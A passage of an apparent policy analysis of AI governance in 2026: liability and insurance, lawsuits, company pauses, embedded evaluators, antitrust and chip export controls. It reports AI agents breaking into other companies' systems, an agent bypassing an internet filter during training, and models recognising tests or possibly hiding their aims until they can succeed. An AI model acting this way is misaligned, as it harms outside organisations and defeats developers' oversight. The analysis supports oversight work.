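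The proposal also requires near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten. Suppose the trillion-dollar firm has a 10 percent chance of a near miss and a 1 percent chance of disaster. Even if damages for a near miss took everything the firm had, its expected punitive damages would be $100 billion, a tenth of the $1 trillion expected harm. For the two to be equal, a near miss would have to be certain.

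An unaligned system that waits to act until it can succeed may produce no near misses. Liability could also lead developers to train away small, visible failures without correcting the aims behind them. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would need to understand the system well to judge whether they would have.

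Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a final judgment can take several years or even decades. The developer may have released several more generations of models by then. They also write that most viable claims end in settlements, which create no new law. Weil responds that companies change their behaviour because they expect to have to pay, so legislators could set the rules before the first case.

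### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes that developers carry liability insurance before they train or deploy a dangerous system, with more coverage required for more capable systems. A developer would have to convince an insurer that the system was safe enough to cover at an affordable price, or convince investors to set aside enough capital instead. The companies most eager to release their models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a problem that van der Merwe and colleagues compare to the winner's curse in auctions. Requiring insurance would help because an insurer with its own money at stake could refuse to cover those companies.

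Compulsory insurance would work much like a licence, except that a private company would decide whether a developer could proceed. Insurers normally calculate premiums from past losses, and AI has little loss history. They often test a model in simulations before insuring it, but a model that recognises a test could mislead an insurer as easily as a regulator. Insurers also cap what they will pay, so if the harm would far exceed the cap, the insurer has no more reason than the developer to care how large the excess is.

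The effect of the requirement would therefore depend heavily on its size. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, describes a policy from the reinsurer Munich Re that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A year earlier, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits* reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. A law requiring $10 billion of cover would force developers to put up their own capital or stop, while a $50 million requirement would be easy to meet and would do little to deter them from risking a catastrophe.

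Anthropic concedes in its share-sale filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Smaller losses can also exceed a developer's coverage. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

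### What insurers cover in 2026

Most ordinary business insurance policies do not mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes it. A business may find out whether it is covered only when it makes a claim.

Insurers are increasingly filing explicit exclusions for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed in 49 states by mid-2026, but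 describes their use so far as limited. The broker Marsh has told insurers that if they impose such exclusions, it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

Other insurers see AI coverage as a new market. From January 2027, Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized American businesses a policy covering AI agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI insurance policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

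Some industry officials want the US government to pay for losses beyond what companies and insurers can bear. Nuclear power has a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to buy insurance and caps their liability. Weil opposes this model for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators can require it, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A cap would help compensate victims but remove the developer's financial reason to prevent the largest disasters.

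### Whether following the law should be a defence

If a developer breaks a safety law, claimants can use the violation as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that obeys the law can cite its compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may still find that it should have done more. Some proposals would protect compliant developers from lawsuits, as California's SB 813 would partly have done for certified developers.

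A liability shield would make the cost of building AI more predictable and spare careful companies from being judged twice. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a conditional shield deserves consideration but warn that it would reduce the incentive to exceed the legal standard. This objection is strong while the standards mostly require publishing plans and reporting accidents, because a developer could meet them all with an unaligned system and then owe nothing for the damage it caused.

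Amodei's November outline would give developers no such shield. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he also rejects relying on liability alone to ensure safety, and wants regulation as well. But he would keep liability based on fault, so Weil's main objection to negligence would still apply.

### Lawsuits over catastrophic risk

Many lawsuits against AI developers concern harm that has already happened. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) lists seven product liability suits that victims and their families filed against OpenAI in one month. Plaintiffs in more recent cases also ask courts to restrict future development.

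On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The groups are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an injunction barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the injunction would also prohibit work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight.

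The groups rely on California's unfair competition law (section 17200). They argue that the companies' conduct violates state policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a California law that prevents developers from claiming in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously, but this does not establish that the companies broke the law.

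A company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. An injunction avoids this problem because it can stop a project before any harm occurs. But the judge would have to decide whether the danger justified a halt and how to tell whether a new model was more capable than the last. The order would also leave developers outside the case free to continue.

Much of the groups' evidence comes from the companies themselves. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint cites Amodei's 2025 suggestion that AI development has a 25 percent chance of leading to disastrous outcomes. Such statements help to show that the companies foresaw the danger, but executives may stop making them if they count against the companies in court.

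State governments are asking for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Because there is no accepted test of alignment, such an order could amount to a ban.

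OpenAI answered Florida's request by noting that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. It also said policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". A judge might accept a voluntary pause as a reason not to intervene, but the company could end the pause at any time, whereas an injunction would bind it until a court lifted the order.

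## Voluntary limits by AI companies

Companies can act faster than legislatures or courts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted training runs, held back models and let outside assessors into their offices, although no law required them to. But a company can loosen limits it set itself, and both have kept the option to do so.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer stopped, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, the same year.

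Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models far better subjects, and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about when alignment researchers can use extra time, but it is weaker against the letter's plan to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The companies were still proposing such rules to one another in November 2026.

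### If-then commitments

The leading companies made if-then commitments instead of pausing. A company names a dangerous capability and promises that if a model reaches it, the company will not release the model, or not train it further, until certain safeguards exist. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and others followed. By 2025 the triggers in Anthropic's policy included the ability to help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons and the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. People who disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive can accept the same promise, because it requires little of the company until a model reaches the trigger.

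OpenAI sets its limits in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, company staff test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside help. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model that reaches the High level of ability needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

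OpenAI can change these rules without anyone's consent. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. The framework led to real precautions when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. But it did not require OpenAI to show that Astra was aligned, because the trigger and most of the safeguards concern what a model can do.

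Anthropic weakened its commitments when they became burdensome. In 2023 it had promised to define safety level ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had already replaced the 2023 text.

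Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

There is some logic to this condition. Suppose the leading company is L months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for p months, while the rival carries on as before. The pause delays the world's most capable system by

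min(p, L)

months, because after L months the rival has caught up. A company that is two months ahead delays the frontier by two months if it pauses for six, and a company with no lead doesn't delay it at all. A pause can still be worthwhile in that case, since the company is at least not building a dangerous system itself and can use the time to make its next one safer. The new condition also removes the promise where it would matter most, in a close race between companies whose safeguards are not ready.

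Karnofsky (2024) defended frequent revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, which came out before most of these changes. He argued that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them as they find faults, much as they do with products. He suggested that critics look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it left open. Anthropic has revised its framework often, but it resolved the question of what to do without adequate safeguards by promising less.

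### The pauses of 2026

The companies' 2026 halts reveal more about them than their frameworks do, because they had to give something up to stop. OpenAI described its August halt in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run restarted on August 28 | Work that met stricter security rules |
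| Anthropic, August | Outside cyberattack tests; riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments | Other training |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | End date unclear | Existing products |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Work on a successor, released in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research runs; product releases |
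| Anthropic, for each new frontier model | Use of the model in capability research | 14 days | Use of it for alignment, security and safety |

Both August halts came after the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and to train models to stop safely when a task is broken. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects after the Hugging Face attack and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

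OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It has since said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

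Some of the paused work has evidently resumed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and on November 30 it wrote about the pause in the past tense. But it is unclear when the pause ended and which safeguards led OpenAI to end it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its condition.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. GPT-6.2 Astra, a model of comparable capability, came out about a month after GPT-6.1's planned October release, so the halt caused only a short delay. GPT-6.2 may have been safer than the model it replaced, but outsiders can't easily judge this because it also showed more signs of recognising tests.

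In November, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models because it had decided to require more security and better alignment first. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and is now moving more than 100 others. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make weights harder to steal. Staff are also improving the data and environments used in training, and checking whether new algorithms would make models harder to monitor. The delay was still in force in early December. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic will extend it if security hasn't improved enough by January, while smaller research runs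 recover part of the lost time.

A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. The post accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share-sale filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. This objection is weaker than the one about verification, because pretraining creates the next, more capable model, so delaying it reduces future danger even if today's sales are unaffected.

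The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and a better method for supervising models can also make them more capable. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which AI systems help to build their successors. Like the longer wait he wants the law to require, it has the most effect when development is fast. It adds at most 8 percent to a 180-day cycle, but up to 47 percent to a 30-day one.

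### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check such a promise from inside the company. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside assessors ongoing access close to an employee's. The assessors would verify that the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. He took the idea from regulators who place supervisors inside large banks.

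In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators publish, so Anthropic appears to have compromised.

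Withholding the architecture matters because a design change might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share the design after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

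Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match the commitment. On November 16 the company signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

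These terms give Apollo less access than an employee has. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can study only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, although it may suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further restriction that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

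Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has the final say on much of it. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The criticism describes the terms fairly, but limited access can still produce useful evidence. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and found out a great deal about why the agents did it. Apollo's terms make it difficult to follow an unexpected lead from one model or team to another. thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge.

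Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to what the company promised. In both companies, however, management chooses the evaluators, whose only power is to publish. For example, they could reveal that Anthropic broke its 14-day rule, but they could not stop the company from breaking it.

### A ceiling raised in steps

On November 30, hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would raise the limit as safety methods improve and as people's capabilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. As in Pachocki's essay, the thresholds would be based on perplexity and other tests, and passing the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

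Altman and Brockman's reasoning goes beyond most if-then commitments. They argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its intelligence far exceeded their understanding. On this view, progress in alignment alone would not justify removing the ceiling. OpenAI's position has changed since 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They considered it risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI now says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

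The proposal has the same gaps as Pachocki's essay. It also sets no penalty for breaking the rule and gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. Until those gaps are filled, OpenAI has committed to little except publishing its perplexity scores. Rivals and regulators can compare OpenAI's later claims with those scores, and Amodei welcomed their publication as a step towards a common measure.

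Google, Meta and xAI, which took fewer visible steps to slow down in these months, would also have to agree to a shared ceiling. All three signed the White House Accord. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he supported Amodei's September proposal. Also in September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

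Meta's Muse model had also broken into another company during a cybersecurity test, which Meta attributed to a misconfiguration by its testing contractor. Mark Zuckerberg later said that Meta had delayed a Muse release over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but thought research was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That would not limit models kept for internal use, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

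### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is the obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies agree to produce less or to delay their products, a court may rule the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits. Managers can go to prison for the most serious violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. The European Commission can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for similar agreements, although EU law exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

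Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because competitors cannot justify an agreement not to compete by claiming that competition is dangerous. If AI companies agreed to delay training for safety's sake, a court could reject their defence for the same reason.

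The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A company can slow down without making an agreement with anyone, as Anthropic did. Publishing safety research is also unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and companies can usually develop a common test if each remains free to decide how to use the results. Agreeing on a release date, a cap on computing power or a perplexity limit is much riskier, because it restricts what each company may offer its customers. Even a public promise to pause if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to collude.

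Yet this riskier kind of agreement may also be the most effective. In Gan's model, catastrophe was least likely when all three developers worked at the pace that maximised their joint profit. A competition authority would normally try to break up such an arrangement because a limit on new models could also keep prices high.

Governments can permit safety agreements in several ways. The US Department of Justice can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but this does not stop private lawsuits. Congress could exempt safety agreements that officials supervise from antitrust law, with the exemption expiring unless renewed. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for certain voluntary agreements made under government supervision. The simplest solution is for a government to impose the limit itself, so that companies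 obey a law instead of making a deal. The US government is unlikely to do any of these soon, since Trump has rejected a slowdown.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that legislation takes time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Companies can safely do this for testing and reporting, but they would probably need legal protection before agreeing to a shared limit on training.

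### Whether one company's restraint spreads

Amodei calls his theory of how restraint spreads a "Race to the Top". When a responsible practice leads someone to join Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that it was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

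Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Several published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and soon after Amodei announced embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too. But OpenAI's terms were weaker than what he promised, and a company gives up much less by adopting these practices than by stopping a training run. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's pretraining delay by proposing shared limits rather than delaying its own pretraining. OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents, so they are little evidence that it was imitating Anthropic.

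thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy starts two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the exchange a poor one. The objection depends on how far Anthropic really speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured. It is strongest if other companies copy its capabilities faster than its precautions.

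The claim that restraint merely hands the lead to others has not held for the short delays so far. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic remained a leading developer and then raised about $81 billion in its share sale. But leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a much longer pause by one of them could have a different result.

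How much imitation matters depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead and there is a 30 percent chance that its only close rival will match any pause. If the leader pauses for six months, the expected delay at the frontier is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2, or 3.2 months. A six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks whether or not the rival follows. But if the rival does not follow, the leader's advantage shrinks to about two weeks, and a second six-week pause that the rival also ignores would delay the frontier by only those two weeks.

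## Controls on who gets chips and model weights

How quickly a rival catches up depends on whether it can get enough chips and whether it can copy the leader's models, and governments try to influence both. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Officials can count these chips and often trace who bought them, which they can't do with ideas. Very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them, so officials can also concentrate on those companies.

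### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a circuit on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times longer. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with DUV by printing a layer in several passes, but this is slower and ruins more chips. Chinese companies can't buy EUV machines. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines from ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

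Other machines then deposit and etch the layers of the circuit. Manufacturers package the finished processor with fast memory and install it in a server, and thousands of these servers make up a data centre.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon for DUV only | Refuse licences for machines, spare parts and repairs |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | The same, if the other supplier countries agree |
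| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan), which makes most of the world's advanced chips | Make the factory check whose designs it is producing |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | License memory sold separately from processors |
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia, AMD | License sales according to performance and buyer |
| Data centres | Cloud companies in many countries | Limit who may rent computing power |

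A ban on finished chips can take effect within months, while a ban on chipmaking machines takes years to matter because factories keep using those they already own. But the effects of a machine ban are harder to undo. Factories also need the maker's engineers to keep the machines running. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls a major gap in the controls.

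The United States applies its export controls to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, expanded the rule's coverage of chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

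### What the United States allows

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

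Since January 2026, US officials have decided case by case whether to license exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, with a presumption of denial for more powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also limits an exporter's shipments of a chip to China to half the number it has shipped to American users. The exporter must show that the sale delays no American order, and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), Nvidia's H200 was then roughly 18 months behind the company's best products, and the US government takes 25 percent of the sales.

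China was more reluctant about the sales than the United States. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) relayed a report that ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s but had held back after guidance from Beijing. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing let in a limited number in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to October 25, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

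If 600,000 H200s worked together at 40 percent of full speed, they could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, twenty times the threshold in the American state laws.

Until November a Chinese company could also rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. A rule in force since November 19 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers chips already installed, so an operator may need a licence just to take on a new customer (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule extends to computing used to train models for Chinese companies, but it exempts systems that recommend products or videos (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements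 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because American officials consider diversion from those countries more likely.

Twelve million TPP is a low limit, equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, these chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the European threshold and a fortieth of the American one. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a company might rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. This would work poorly for pretraining a large model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly, but it could work for running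 models or generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

### Three bills in the defence package

Officials can change most of these rules. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of export controls had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Congress is now close to writing some of the limits into law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package. Neither chamber had yet passed the final package, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

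| Bill | What it would change |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access |
| MATCH Act | Restricts chipmaking tools further and presses allies to do the same |
| Chip Security Act | Requires exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or monitor inventory |

According to Eastland, the AI OVERWATCH Act would leave the H200 under case-by-case review. An earlier version gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, yet in early December Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own tracking software.

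The MATCH Act may matter most in the long run, because it targets China's ability to make its own chips. The April version would have banned sales of the more advanced DUV machines to anyone in China and set tighter limits on equipment and repairs for the factories of five named companies, including SMIC and Huawei. The latest version allows repairs with American permission. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls before Washington imposed its own on their companies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the bill goes "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

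A scandal helped the bills advance. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, and American authorities suspect it of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau and colleagues write that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Nobody has proved the allegations. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia contacted Commerce officials.

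### How well the controls have worked

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group could identify, and China about 15 percent. The group's list covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so China's true share could be quite different. The estimate for China also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

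Smuggling is even harder to measure. The think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At an assumed $35,000 per chip, the middle estimate comes to about $5 billion, close to the total value of Megaspeed's purchases. But those purchases don't prove that the chips reached China, and adding the two figures together would be misleading.

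In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Critics of the controls can point out that China has stayed close despite them, and supporters can reply that it has not overtaken a country with several times its computing power. Nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without controls. The lag is also a poor measure of how many copies of a model each country can run, which depends on chips even after the model has been built.

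The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A year later, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's.

### Keeping a rival behind and having fewer projects

Supporters of export controls often move between the aims of keeping China behind the United States and reducing the number of projects that could build an unaligned system. A control can serve both if it prevents a careless project from ever reaching dangerous capabilities, but the American rules mostly pursue the first. The January rule requires checking whether a sale would reduce the supply of chips in the United States, but not whether the buyer, or the American customer who gets the chips instead, can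 keep a powerful system under control. Export controls do not restrict OpenAI, the American company whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

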